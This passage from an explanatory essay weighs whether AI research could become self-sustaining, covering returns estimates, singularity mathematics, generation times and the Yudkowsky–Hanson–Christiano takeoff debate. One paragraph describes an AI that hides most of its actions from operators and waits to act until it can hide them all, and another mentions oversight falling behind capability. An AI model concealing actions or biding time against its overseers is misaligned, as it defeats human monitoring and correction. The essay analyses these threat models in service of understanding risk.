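A deeper problem is that measuring AI labour with a single number treats quantity and quality as interchangeable. Tadepalli, who works at the research institute GovAI, illustrates this with Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. The standard equation implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better research than Radford, which few people in the field would believe. It also implies that enough copies of a mediocre model would be as good as a brilliant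 one.

### Two conditions instead of one

Tadepalli therefore splits AI's contribution into capability, which is the share of research tasks AI can do, and efficiency, which is how much output a given amount of computing produces on those tasks. Research needs every kind of task, and doing more of one only partly makes up for doing less of another, so acceleration can sustain itself only if capability and efficiency both improve fast enough.

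If only efficiency improves, AI needs less and less compute for the tasks it can already do, but people still have to do the rest, and those tasks limit the pace of progress. If only capability improves, AI can do more kinds of work, but the same chips supply the same total amount of AI labour, now spread over more tasks. Greater efficiency increases that total, much as population growth increases the number of researchers in Jones's model.

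Each condition has its own returns figure, which must exceed 1. For efficiency, Tadepalli divides progress of 0.92 a year by growth in research staff of 0.86 a year and gets 1.07. (Both rates are in natural logarithms, equivalent to about 2.5-fold and 2.4-fold growth a year.) This means that doubling cumulative research effort makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, which is above the minimum twofold gain needed to support the next doubling.

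Capability is harder to measure because nobody has a complete list of research tasks. Tadepalli instead uses METR's time horizons, which have doubled every 131 days since 2023, and attributes 46 per cent of that growth to software and the rest to larger training runs. Tadepalli then considers how research work divides between short and long tasks, and estimates that each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60 per cent of the work that people still have to do. These estimates give a returns figure of 3.45, far above the threshold.

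The margin is less secure than it looks. The 60 per cent comes from the lengths of METR's test tasks. Only 15 of the tasks with measured times took people longer than four hours, and none took longer than 18.5 hours, though these longer tasks matter most for the future. Fitting the same curve to tasks above one hour, as Tadepalli does for the low end of the range, would reduce 3.45 to about 1.4. The figure for how far AI work can substitute for human work is also borrowed, from models of the whole economy, because no estimate exists for AI research. Assuming no substitution would also reduce 3.45 to about 1.4, and making both pessimistic assumptions would reduce it to about 0.5.

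To combine the uncertainties, Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations, each with different values for the inputs. The 95 per cent interval was 0.45 to 2.52 for the efficiency figure and 0.60 to 8.22 for the capability figure. Both conditions held in 49 per cent of the simulations, only the capability condition in 37 per cent, and only the efficiency condition in 7 per cent.

The 49 per cent is the share of simulations that ended in an intelligence explosion when the inputs ranged over the published evidence, and Tadepalli warns against reading it as the probability of one. A different choice of ranges would give a different share. The finding that efficiency is the more likely obstacle is more robust, since efficiency was the lower of the two figures in 80 per cent of the simulations. Knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45 per cent of the uncertainty about the outcome, while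 knowing all the other inputs together would remove only 24 per cent. The share of simulations that ended in an explosion rose from zero in the fifth with the slowest efficiency progress to 85 per cent in the fifth with the fastest.

This ranking of the unknowns depends in part on a narrow range for the growth of research effort, from 0.64 to 1.15 a year. That growth rate depends heavily on who is counted. Tadepalli counts staff at the leading laboratories. Research and engineering staff across the whole sector have grown by only about 23 per cent a year, and dividing by that rate would raise the efficiency figure from 1.07 to more than 4. Adding the computing used for experiments to the research effort would instead lower the figure to 0.8. Counting staff at the leading laboratories is reasonable because they build the models in question, but they also use ideas that outsiders publish.

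The model leaves out some factors that could change its results in either direction. It does not include experiment compute as a possible bottleneck. It represents AI with better research judgement than any human only as a gain in efficiency on the task of choosing what to study. It also assumes that some tasks always remain for people, so it cannot describe a fully automated laboratory, which is the case Forethought starts from.

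### Why estimates of efficiency progress differ

Estimates of the rate of efficiency progress differ by a factor of more than ten, which is a problem if the rate matters this much. Tadepalli averages four of them, giving half the weight to the first. The last column of the table below divides each estimate by the same growth in research staff, 0.86 a year.

| What the estimate tracks | Yearly gain in efficiency | Implied efficiency returns |
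|---|---|---|
| Cost of running open models at a fixed score on science questions, after removing cheaper hardware | 3.2-fold | 1.36 |
| Computing needed to train a language model to a fixed level, 2012–2023 | 2.7-fold | 1.15 |
| Computing needed to train an image recogniser to a fixed level | 2.5-fold | 1.07 |
| Gains in training language models that do not depend on scale, 2012–2023 | 1.09-fold | 0.10 |

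The first three agree fairly well. The fourth comes from Hans Gundlach and colleagues, who retrained older network designs with and without individual innovations to measure what each contributed. They accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency over 11 years, but a factor of about 2,700 came from changes whose benefit grows with the size of the training run. Improvements that help equally at any size contributed only the remaining factor of 2.6.

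So two analysts can look at the same history and report either enormous progress or hardly any. The Transformer and its successors saved a vast amount of computing for a company training at the largest scale, and much less for someone with a single chip. It is unclear which figure is right for a software explosion. If the stock of chips is fixed, companies can't keep moving to larger scales where old ideas save more computing, which favours the low estimate. Forethought similarly worries that researchers have been making the easy improvements at each new scale of hardware. But the fixed stock would be very large, and the savings already available at that scale would still count. Without the low estimate, the weighted average of the other three would put the efficiency returns at 1.26 instead of 1.07.

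Analysts also differ over whether to measure the cost of training a model or of running it. An automated workforce depends on running costs, but the long data series cover training. Prices are the easiest evidence on running costs, but raw prices are misleading. The price of reaching a given score has fallen between ninefold and 900-fold a year, depending on the test and the score. Part of this fall comes from cheaper hardware and thinner profit margins. Another part comes from companies spending more on training so that a smaller model can do the job, which shifts costs from running to training.

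The speed of progress also depends on the task. In OpenAI's older measurements, collected by Forethought, training efficiency doubled every 16 months for image recognition, every four months for the board game Go and every 25 days for the video game Dota. The fastest rates cover short periods after researchers first took up a problem, when easy gains are plentiful.

In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel reports a study he carried out with the Princeton student Jerry Han, comparing training data and network designs from 2019 to 2026. They found that data explained more of the progress in pre-training (the stage in which a model learns to predict text) than designs did, so an estimate that counted only new designs would miss more than half of that progress. Most of the improvement in public data sets came from better ways to filter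 text and generate artificial text. Patel also concludes that ordinary machine learning researchers made these advances and that AI could take over their work. This is plausible for filtering but less clear for data that only experts in other fields can provide, and we can learn little about such data from public collections of web text.

### Do returns diminish too fast?

The best-known evidence that research gets harder is *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. They calculated that sustaining the regular doubling of chip density took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s, and they found the same pattern in other fields. Thorstad makes this one of his main arguments in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*. He reasons that if each improvement takes more effort than the last, a growing workforce of machines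 may only keep the pace steady.

All the models above already assume that ideas get harder to find, which β represents. That assumption alone doesn't determine which side of the threshold AI research is on. Chips are Bloom's most famous example of rising difficulty, yet they are also one of the fields with the highest returns. Forethought estimates that the cost of computing has halved about seven times for each doubling of cumulative research spending, or five times for graphics chips since 2006, although these figures may be somewhat too high. The industry needed many more researchers, but computing improved far faster than research effort grew. If chips had been able to design and manufacture their own successors all along, rising difficulty would not have stopped an explosion.

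In the economy as a whole, by contrast, research effort has grown faster than income per head for many decades, which implies returns below 1. AI software could resemble either case. Direct estimates put its returns between the two, close to the threshold of 1.

Thorstad also argues that intelligence rises more slowly than the resources behind it. Exponential growth in computing power, for example, has brought only linear gains in the ratings of chess programs. But chess ratings are logarithmic. A lead of 400 points means odds of about ten to one, and a lead of 800 points about a hundred to one, so linear gains in rating are exponential gains in the odds of beating a fixed opponent. This is the problem with scales that Chalmers noticed, so the chess ratings can't settle the matter for either side. The equation requires a measure of how much research a system gets done.

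Ramez Naam, a futurist and science fiction writer who is usually optimistic about technology, offers the most specific sceptical estimate. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam (2026) uses the model of Cunningham and colleagues to conclude that the feedback loop would have to be five to ten times as strong as it is now to sustain itself. He also argues that AI benchmarks show sharply diminishing returns and that keeping up the current pace takes exponentially more resources.

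The last two arguments depend heavily on which measures are plotted. One index of AI capability that Tadepalli cites rises by about 0.57 units a year, while METR's time horizon, over some of the same years, has been doubling every few months. Spending has grown exponentially throughout. Plotted against spending, the index shows diminishing returns, because each unit costs several times as much as the last. The time horizon does not, because it multiplies as spending multiplies, even though both graphs describe the same models. The research equation predicts that steady growth requires exponentially growing resources at any value of β above 0, including the low value for chips. The informative comparison is between the exponential growth rates of effort and research capacity, and it requires an estimate of r.

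Naam's factor of five to ten is a better argument because it concerns the strength of the loop itself. It is much more pessimistic than the calibration in the paper he builds on, where the loop would need to be less than twice as strong (15 per cent instead of 9). The two coauthors who wrote the METR note call their own calibration "very loose" and a first draft. They are least certain about how much a gain in model capability speeds up the discovery of better algorithms, and small differences in assumptions about this can change the answer greatly. They think an acceleration could fizzle out for several reasons, such as shortages of data or computing power, but they don't find the evidence for any of these overwhelming and can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Naam says that he could be wrong and that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

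Later contributions have mostly repeated this pattern. Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, summarises an analysis by the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who found that AI progress has accelerated while each unit of it has become more expensive. They conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, which makes an explosion less likely. They are right that this lowers the likelihood, since a higher β lowers both p and r, but only a β larger than λ would rule an explosion out. Smith also lists Naam's point that the rate of AI progress shows no sign of speeding up, which Garicano and Imas evidently dispute. Even if Naam were right, a steady trend over two or three years can exclude little, as the rows for 1.05 and 0.95 in the table of doublings show.

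Sceptics may have a stronger case on the other brake, duplicated effort, which gets less attention. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* argues that the more computing power and AI agents a company puts on a problem, the more loss and repetition it gets. Naam (2026), in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, likewise doubts that large numbers of agents working in parallel will bring dramatic gains. Copies of one model have the same training, so they may well think of the same experiments. If so, λ would be lower for AI than for people, and estimates of r from the history of human research would be too high for AI. For example, if AI agents had half the λ of people, an r of 1.4 would fall to 0.7.

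A company could avoid some duplicated work by running fewer copies at higher speed, since one researcher who thinks ten times as fast has no colleagues whose work it might repeat. By sharing every result with all its agents at once, it could also coordinate them better than a scientific field coordinates its members. Neither Forethought nor Tadepalli has measured λ for AI agents. Their estimates come from years when people did nearly all the research.

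## Whether growth past the threshold would reach a singularity

If the returns to research are above 1, the research equation implies that efficiency will become infinite in a finite time, a forecast that hardly anyone believes. With Chan and colleagues' central values and a first doubling in 4.5 months, infinitely many doublings fit into 19 months. Ord asks which assumptions produce this mathematical singularity and how likely they are to hold.

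### Why the standard equation always ends in an asymptote

In the equation rate = k × A^p, if p is above 1, each doubling of A takes a fixed fraction of the time the previous one took. However close to 1 that fraction is, the doubling times have a finite sum, so the equation reaches a singularity in finite time. If the first doubling takes a year, the singularity is about 29 years away when p is 1.05 and about 1,400 years away when p is 1.001.

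*Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (Moravec, 1999) models computers producing the knowledge that makes the next computers faster. The roboticist Hans Moravec first assumed that each addition to knowledge multiplied computer speed, and the resulting curve had an asymptote. If computing power rose only in proportion to knowledge, progress was exponential. But if it rose with the square of knowledge, because there were more computers as well as faster ones, there was an asymptote again. Moravec was surprised that this weaker assumption was enough to produce one, and he found the cases in between hard to solve.

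Four years later, Moravec had solved some of them. *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (Moravec, 2003) multiplied A by its own logarithm instead of raising it to a power. In Ord's version, the rate of progress is A × log A. A then grows as a double exponential, squaring in every period of a fixed length. Starting from 2, it reaches 4, 16, 256, 65,536 and, after five periods, 4.3 billion. This is much faster than exponential growth, but A remains finite at every date.

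The two cases differ in how quickly the doubling time shrinks. With Chan and colleagues' values, the hundredth doubling takes about a millionth as long as the fiftieth. With A × log A it takes about half as long, because later doubling times shrink roughly like the series 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. That series has no finite sum, so infinitely many doublings would take forever. The sum keeps growing because a third plus a quarter is more than a half, the next four terms add more than another half, and so do the next eight.

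Ord states the general condition for any rule f(A) that gives the rate of progress at each level of A. The time needed for a small gain is the size of the gain divided by the rate, so the time needed to reach infinity is:

t* = ∫ dA / f(A), from today's level of A upwards

Growth ends in an asymptote if the total time needed to pass through every higher level of A is finite and progress never stalls on the way. The total is finite whenever A increases at a rate proportional to a power of A above 1. Economists model growth with such powers, so all faster-than-exponential growth in their models ends in an asymptote. A rate proportional to A × log A narrowly fails to produce one, but squaring the logarithm is enough to make the total finite.

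Ord later discovered that Kurzweil had proposed A × log A in a 2003 exchange with Vinge and Moravec. Although Kurzweil is the writer most closely associated with the technological singularity, he did not expect a mathematical one. He thought the long history of technology already showed double-exponential growth, and he could not see how a finite world would produce infinite knowledge.

The rule is plausible if the two factors have different sources. Suppose A is the number of AI researchers, and each one's contribution rises with log A because they learn a little from each other. Their total contribution then grows as A × log A. But the duplicated work and rising difficulty discussed earlier could easily push growth out of this narrow range. Ord would have treated the rule as a footnote if the equation had no other problem.

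### Generation time and Ord's theorem

The equation also treats feedback as continuous, with each small improvement immediately helping to produce the next. In practice, an improvement helps only after a full cycle of the feedback loop. Ord calls the length of this cycle the "generation time", a term from the study of population growth and nuclear chain reactions. His examples range from seconds for rewriting the software around a model, through months for designing a better pre-training run, to decades for replacing the machines that print chips.

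If A starts at 1 and grows continuously at a rate of A², it reaches infinity after one unit of time. If the improvement is delayed so that A² is added in steps one unit apart, A is only 2 at that moment, and the next steps take it to 6, 42, 1,806 and 3.3 million. A still remains finite at any given date, because only finitely many steps can happen before then and each adds a finite amount.

An asymptote is possible in discrete steps only if the steps themselves get shorter. Ord's theorem gives two conditions:

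1. The generation times T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … have a finite sum, so that infinitely many loops fit into a finite time. Ord calls this the Zeno condition.
2. The gains in A, added up over all the loops, grow without limit.

Growth reaches a singularity if and only if the loops shorten fast enough for their total time to be finite and the gains add up to an infinite total. Moravec had found the first condition for computers that design faster computers. If the nth generation is n times as fast as the first, the loops take 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, and their total time grows without limit. If it is n² times as fast, they take 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on, which add up to about 1.64 times the length of the first loop.

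Ord illustrates the theorem with two extreme processes. In one, each loop multiplies A by 2^A and the nth loop takes 1/n as long as the first, but there is no asymptote. The other process does have an asymptote, although its nth loop adds only 1/n to A and takes 1/n^1.01 as long as the first, which is barely shorter than 1/n.

Knowing whether a process has an asymptote tells us little about the scale of events. In these examples, suppose A starts at 1 and the first loop takes one month. The process without an asymptote produces a 620-digit number in just over two months. The process with an asymptote takes more than eight years to reach it, and A is only about 800 the day before. People living through an explosion would care about how far growth goes in the next year or two, but an asymptote only describes what the curve does in the limit.

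### A floor under the loop

The best-known account of an explosion through shorter loops is Ray Solomonoff's *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985). Solomonoff observed that the cost of computing halved about every four years. He reasoned that the halving time would fall to two years once artificial computer scientists equalled the human ones in number, and would keep falling as their numbers rose. His equations reach infinity after 4.62 years if each year's spending would buy enough AI researchers, at the starting prices, to match the whole human computer science community. At a tenth of that spending it takes 11.11 years, and at a hundredth 21.51 years, so a hundredfold cut in the budget delays the infinity by only about 17 years. Solomonoff took the infinity as a sign that the equations break down nearby, but he still thought it very likely that the scientific community would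 expand a hundredfold within the 11 years.

Ord reduces the model to the series in Yudkowsky's essay, where successive doublings take 2 years, 1 year, 6 months and so on, with the asymptote at year 4. Each loop produces exactly one doubling, so the generation time is also the doubling time.

Now suppose that no loop can take less than three months, about the time that Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) gives for training a leading model. The first four doublings are unaffected and finish at year 3.75. After that, every doubling takes three months, so growth is exponential at sixteenfold a year.

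| Years | Loops keep halving | Loops never shorter than 3 months | Steady doubling every 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 2.8 |
| 3.75 | 16 | 16 | 3.7 |
| 4 | no finite value | 32 | 4 |
| 5 | – | 512 | 5.7 |
| 6 | – | 8,192 | 8 |
| 10 | – | 540 million | 32 |

The floor removes the asymptote, but most people would still call the remaining growth an explosion. Cunningham and colleagues would not, because they define an intelligence explosion as capabilities going to infinity in finite time. Ord warns that faster progress could be dangerous even if the shape of the curve stayed the same. If automation made research run ten times as fast, a decade of progress would take one year.

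Ord thinks a floor of some kind is particularly likely. A few loops are already very short, but they cover a tiny part of what makes AI better at research. For instance, an AI agent that keeps rewriting its own supporting software would soon run out of improvements if the underlying model stayed the same.

### Why a shrinking doubling time proves little

Ord calculates the doubling time by dividing the time a loop takes (the generation time) by the number of times capability doubles in that loop. A loop that takes one month and doubles capability therefore has the same doubling time as one that takes two months and quadruples it.

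Suppose every loop takes exactly three months, and successive loops improve capability by factors of 2, 4, 16 and 256. As in Solomonoff's story, the doubling time halves at every step, from 3 months to 1.5, 0.75 and then 0.375. It will fall below any limit if the pattern continues, but there is no asymptote because each loop still takes three months. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a survey of recursive self-improvement, makes the converse point that larger gains in one generation do not necessarily shorten the next.

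Rising growth rates are equally inconclusive. Ord describes a measure that grows by 10, 20 and then 30 per cent in successive months. If the rate kept rising by ten percentage points a month, the measure would eventually outgrow any exponential but still be finite on every date, although readers of the economic models would take the first three months for the start of a curve with a vertical asymptote.

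Measurements over a limited period cannot show whether an asymptote is coming unless the analyst assumes a form for the equation. The two conditions concern the entire future of the process, and a slow period now could be followed by a faster one. Ord therefore suggests that governments might require leading laboratories to report their generation times, especially for pre-training and for post-training on problems with checkable answers.

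### What Davidson and others make of the delay

Tom Davidson examined the delay from retraining a year before Ord did. His note for Forethought starts from the estimate that, after full automation, AI software has to double about five times before the pace of progress doubles. Retraining adds a sixth doubling, which an AI company uses to train an equally capable model in half the time. Progress still accelerates, but the acceleration takes only about 20 per cent longer.

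Davidson's analysis does not conflict with Ord's theorem, because its training times keep halving and so satisfy the Zeno condition. The analysis depends on the company being able to split training across enough chips at once, and Davidson says retraining could slow an explosion much more if it can't. His conclusion that retraining will not block acceleration therefore holds as long as training runs can keep getting shorter, which Ord expects to be difficult.

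If training time halves once every six doublings of software, a 100-day training run would shrink to one day only after about 40 doublings, a trillionfold gain. AI software could well reach its limit before then, so a one-day minimum on training time would hardly matter if training sped up this gradually.

A sudden start is different, because companies would have had no time to shorten their training runs in advance. Davidson also built a simple spreadsheet model in which the first fully automated researcher takes 100 days to train. In this model, software reaches infinity after about 5 months if improvements take effect at once, and after about 16 months if the company has to keep retraining. If training starts at 30 days, retraining only roughly doubles the time. Some improvements, such as better prompts and cheaper ways to run a model, need no retraining, and the spreadsheet leaves out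 the extra speed they could bring.

The most detailed mathematical follow-up is *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026). Li, Gao and colleagues report that Chan and colleagues, who include Davidson and his Forethought coauthor Eth, build on Ord's discussion of the time between rounds. Chan and colleagues also treat "infinite progress in finite time" as the point where their model breaks down.

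Li and colleagues then add a delay to the research equation. New ideas enlarge the AI workforce only after deployment, but they immediately make further ideas harder to find. They prove that any fixed delay, however short, removes the asymptote for every value of r. With Chan and colleagues' central values and a three-month delay, the logarithm of capability eventually doubles about every 6.4 months. A thousandfold gain would then become a millionfold one in about half a year, and a trillionfold one about half a year later. The proof doesn't cover a system that can also improve instantly, so someone who expects same-day gains could still argue for a singularity. But Ord's reply about rewriting the software around an unchanged model applies to most of those gains.

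The same paper shows how a company could remove the asymptote by moving a growing share of its AI researchers to other work, such as safety. To slow growth to an exponential, that share would have to reach 47 per cent by the time capability had risen tenfold and 85 per cent by the time it had risen a thousandfold. Moving a constant share, even a large one, would only postpone the asymptote. Exponential growth would not guarantee control either. Li and colleagues construct a case in which capability has no asymptote and nearly all researchers end up working on oversight, but oversight still falls ever further behind.

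Even without any delay, the date of the asymptote would be uncertain, because ideas arrive at random. Li and colleagues calculate that if progress consists of many ideas worth 1 per cent each, the asymptote has a 90 per cent chance of falling between 15.5 and 17.9 months from the start. If it consists of rare tenfold breakthroughs, the range is 7 to 57 months. As the date approaches, the uncertainty shrinks only in proportion to the time left. These figures illustrate the theorems and are not forecasts, since nobody knows the typical size of an idea.

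### Ceilings and S-curves

There is a famous precedent for predicting the date of a singularity from a growth curve. In 1960, as Li and colleagues recount, Heinz von Foerster and two coauthors fitted a hyperbola (the curve that rate = k × A² produces) to two millennia of world population. The fitted curve reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. That date has passed and the population is still finite, because its growth had stopped following the curve decades earlier.

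Most growth that looks exponential is the early part of an S-curve, which levels off below a ceiling. The usual equation for an S-curve subtracts from exponential growth a term that is tiny at first and large later. At 1 per cent of its ceiling, a quantity still grows at 99 per cent of the exponential rate, so early data contain almost no trace of the ceiling. At half the ceiling, it grows at half the exponential rate. Ord points out that subtracting a similar term makes a curve with a vertical asymptote level off instead.

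An intelligence explosion could stop at any of several limits. Even a perfect reasoner would have to run experiments to learn about the world, and would fail to predict chaotic systems. Its resources would also be limited for a very long time to those of the solar system, which has only one of the galaxy's 200 billion stars. Growth may stop well below those limits, because silicon chips may reach the best design possible in silicon, neural networks may reach their best possible performance, and training data may lack knowledge that nobody has written down. Explosions could also end at different levels if different systems run into different limits. Writers who assume that an explosion would end in near-omniscience overlook the lower limits, and they tend to assume that every explosion would end at the same level.

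The steep part of the curve still matters. Without a floor on doubling time, capability in Solomonoff's story grows from 16 times its starting level to 1,024 times in under three months. A model that is accurate only up to that point still covers most of what people wanted to know.

Ord combines the two kinds of limit in a sequence he considers plausible. Human researchers first produce exponential growth at the familiar pace. As AI takes over their work, the generation time falls and growth becomes faster than exponential. Once the generation time cannot fall any further, growth becomes exponential again at a much higher rate, and it finally levels off as AI approaches a ceiling. In this sequence, the faster-than-exponential phase is a transition between two steady growth rates, and it could be brief or last for years.

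### The missing scale for intelligence

The models in the last section mostly plot the efficiency of AI software, so they describe a growing supply of AI labour. In an afterthought to his article, Solomonoff argued that a machine with the capacity of many brains would achieve much more than that many separate scientists, because its parts could share every detail of their thinking, while people have to talk. If he was right, measuring AI labour as a number of researchers underestimates what one larger mind could do.

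Even if efficiency reached a singularity, AI might not surpass people at everything. Efficiency could rise without limit while the system stayed mediocre at tasks whose answers cannot be scored automatically. Ord notes that much recent progress depends on automatic scoring.

Measuring intelligence directly requires agreement on what it is. The AI researcher François Chollet defines it as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, so a system that gained many skills through vast amounts of training might not score highly. Even a ranking of systems from less to more intelligent would not determine what numbers to assign them. The same series of machines could be scored 2, 4, 16, 256, 65,536, which is double exponential growth. Taking base-2 logarithms of those scores gives 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, which is exponential growth, and taking logarithms again gives 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, which is linear.

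Whether growth is faster than exponential therefore depends on the scale. An asymptote remains on a logarithmic scale, because when a quantity goes to infinity, so does its logarithm. This is an advantage of Ord's distinction, but it does not hold for every change of scale, since one measure can go to infinity where another reaches a finite maximum. A system that answers 99 per cent of questions correctly makes one error in a hundred answers, and one that answers 99.9 per cent correctly makes one in a thousand. At 100 per cent, the average number of answers between errors is infinite, although the system has only stopped making errors. The first mathematical description of a black hole had the same problem. It had a singularity at the event horizon, and physicists established decades later that this came from the choice of coordinates.

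METR's time horizon is partly a measure of this kind. A model that never failed at the sort of computer work METR tests would have an infinite time horizon, but it might still be poor at learning from experience or thinking of new ideas. Another system could do harder work with far less computing power. A time horizon heading for an asymptote would be strong evidence about reliability on those tasks, but much weaker evidence that the AI research loop was approaching a singularity.

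## Whether the crossing would be sudden or gradual

The condition for self-sustaining progress can be exact even if AI progress doesn't change abruptly when a company meets it. The research equation gives an exact condition, but progress just above it looks much like progress just below it for years. Whether anyone would notice at the time that a company had met the condition is a separate question.

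Garfinkel (2020), in *On classic arguments for AI discontinuities*, distinguishes the claim that highly capable AI will emerge suddenly from the claim that its arrival will have an explosive aftermath. Writers had tended to treat the two as one, but AI could improve gradually for decades and still set off an explosion at the end.

Writers on this subject call the transition a "takeoff". A fast or hard takeoff lasts hours to months, and a slow or soft one lasts years. Even a slow takeoff would be much faster than any economic growth so far.

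### Yudkowsky's case for a sudden change

In late 2008 Yudkowsky argued about takeoff with Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, on the blog Overcoming Bias. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the exchange as a book. ("Foom" is their word for the sound of an AI taking off.) Yudkowsky expected one project's AI to go from unremarkable to overwhelming in weeks or even hours. He rebuilt his case in a long report, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). In *New report*, he introduced it as a more compact and, he hoped, more coherent successor to the debate. The rebuilt case rests on four premises.

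One argument for a sudden crossing is that a small change in the design of a mind can produce a huge change in what it can do. Humans and chimpanzees separated only a few million years ago and still have very similar brains, but only humans have built nuclear reactors. Natural selection adds only a few genes at a time, so Yudkowsky infers that some modest change to a chimpanzee-like brain made many skills possible at once, including skills that none of our ancestors needed. He infers that AI developers could come across a similar change.

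The comparison with chimpanzees shows that such a jump is possible. It is weaker evidence about speed, because people with modern brains lived for a couple of hundred thousand years before anyone smelted iron. Much of the gap between us and chimpanzees comes from language and accumulated knowledge. Yudkowsky accepts that people needed both, but points out that neither required a new brain design, so they came very quickly by evolution's standards.

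His second premise is that extra thinking power keeps bringing gains over the relevant range. Brain tissue uses a lot of energy, so natural selection enlarges a brain only while the benefits of the extra tissue outweigh the energy it uses. Our ancestors' brains kept growing for millions of years, which Yudkowsky reads as a sign that each additional bit of brain was becoming more valuable, presumably because the wiring was improving. Better algorithms might likewise make each additional chip more valuable. But natural selection favours whatever increases the number of surviving offspring, and a bigger brain may have done that mainly by helping individuals compete with others who had bigger brains too. In that case, the growth of our ancestors' brains would be weak evidence about the returns to AI research.

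The third premise is that an AI can reinvest its gains. People have improved their tools, their writing and their scientific methods, but their brains have stayed much the same, whereas an AI could improve the intelligence that makes the improvements. Yudkowsky argued that such a process should either die out or accelerate explosively, because steady growth would need an improbably exact rate of diminishing returns. The equation supports this argument, since growth is exponential only when p is exactly 1, but it doesn't support his timescale of weeks or hours. Even Chan and colleagues' central estimates put a tenfold speed-up about 17 months after full automation.

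Finally, the gains have to accumulate in one place faster than others can copy them. This is the premise Hanson attacked hardest.

### Hanson on many small innovations

Hanson thought technology advances mostly through a very large number of small innovations, each useful in a limited setting and made by different people. Firms buy these innovations from each other, copy them and lose them to departing staff. He doubted that intelligence was an exception, with a few deep secrets that one team might find first. He expected a capable AI to need a vast stock of specific knowledge that no single project could produce.

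He cited Douglas Engelbart's laboratory as a precedent. In the 1960s it developed the computer mouse and early hypertext, partly so that the team could use its own tools to build better ones. Despite this loop of self-improvement, the team did not leave the rest of the computer industry behind, and other people took up its ideas. Yudkowsky replied that the loop was too weak, because better tools sped up only a small part of the team's work and its members still did all their thinking with the same brains.

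Hanson thought that machine intelligence could move the world economy into a much faster mode of growth, as farming and industry had done before, but that the different parts of the economy would speed up more or less together. He and Yudkowsky disagreed mainly about whether one project could get far ahead of everyone else.

Later developments have partly supported both Yudkowsky and Hanson. A single network design now handles prose, code and mathematics, which is hard to reconcile with Hanson's emphasis on separate stocks of knowledge. Yudkowsky has claimed that this kind of generality refutes Hanson. But innovations have spread much as Hanson expected. Chan and colleagues cite a May 2026 estimate that open models trail the best closed ones by four months. That lead means little at the current pace, but if progress were ten times faster, it would equal more than three years of progress at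 today's rate. Hanson's argument therefore depends on copying speeding up along with research.

### Christiano on the slightly worse version

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2018) made the best-known argument for a gradual takeoff in *Takeoff speeds*. He reasoned that before anybody builds an incredibly intelligent AI, somebody will build a slightly worse one, which would affect economic growth and military power nearly as much. The most powerful systems would therefore arrive in a world that earlier systems had already transformed.

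Paul Christiano's test for a slow takeoff is whether world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Output currently doubles about every 25 years, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a blog essay on the dispute. A four-year doubling means growth of 19 per cent a year, so even a slow takeoff would feel fast to people living through it.

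The historical record mostly supports Christiano's view. *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, by the forecasting group AI Impacts, measures a discontinuity by how many years of progress at the earlier rate would have produced the same gain. By that measure, large jumps are extremely rare across all technologies. The group has found no convincing argument for expecting one in AI, although it regards the question as open. Christiano himself names nuclear weapons as the biggest exception.

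He also responds to the argument from chimpanzees. He argues that evolution did not select chimpanzees for skill at science or engineering, so those abilities could appear late and all at once. AI developers do want useful systems, so if general intelligence is useful, they will pursue it as soon as they can build a poor version, even if that makes their systems slower or more expensive, and improve it from there. Ngo criticises this reply in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, but moves only slightly towards expecting a very fast takeoff.

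Yudkowsky went through the essay point by point in September 2021 and then debated it with Christiano. They agree that weaker systems will come first, but Yudkowsky denies that a system with 95 per cent of the technology will have anything like 95 per cent of the effect. He points out that the Wright brothers' earlier prototypes did not fly just a bit more slowly than the one that worked, and that nobody launched a currency with most of Bitcoin's ideas a year before Bitcoin and got a tenth of its transactions. He thinks the human case reveals a fact about the space of possible minds, in which "you move a bump and get a lump of capability", whatever evolution was aiming for.

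Examples like Bitcoin are weaker evidence than they seem, because Yudkowsky picked them for their suddenness and Christiano's claim is about what usually happens. Yudkowsky's best reply is that a smooth rise in an AI's abilities could cross a threshold in the outside world and change its behaviour overnight. An AI that could hide 95 per cent of its actions from its operators would have good reason to behave and wait, while one that could hide all of them might act. This is a serious argument about the control threshold, but it does not show that the pace of AI research would jump.

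Christiano's best argument for a gradual crossing starts from the point at which AI contributes as much to AI research as people do, making total progress twice as fast. If people alone were doubling the quality of AI every year, AI would overtake them when it could also double it in about a year. He sees no reason for AI to stay irrelevant until it could do so in ten seconds. If some system could explode in a day, an earlier one could have exploded in a month, so the explosion would have started with the earlier system.

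He allows one important exception. He thinks a hard takeoff is very likely if people refuse to use AI to speed up AI research, or are unable to for reasons unrelated to its abilities, and then one day become willing. For example, a long ban on automated research followed by a sudden repeal could produce the abrupt change that technical progress alone would not.

Christiano remarked that mediocre self-improvement will come before great self-improvement. Yudkowsky replied by returning to the nuclear pile, which he said behaves very differently at a multiplication factor of 0.999 than at 1.001. This is true for uranium because the generations are so short. At a factor of 1.0006, Fermi's pile needed about 1,155 generations to double its activity, which took two minutes, or roughly a tenth of a second per generation. If each AI system took three months to build its successor, the same factor would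 double the pace of research in about 290 years.

An abrupt change in AI research therefore requires the factor to jump well above 1 or the generation time to become much shorter. The chimpanzee comparison is an argument for the jump, and much of Yudkowsky's case depends on it.

### The arithmetic of partial automation

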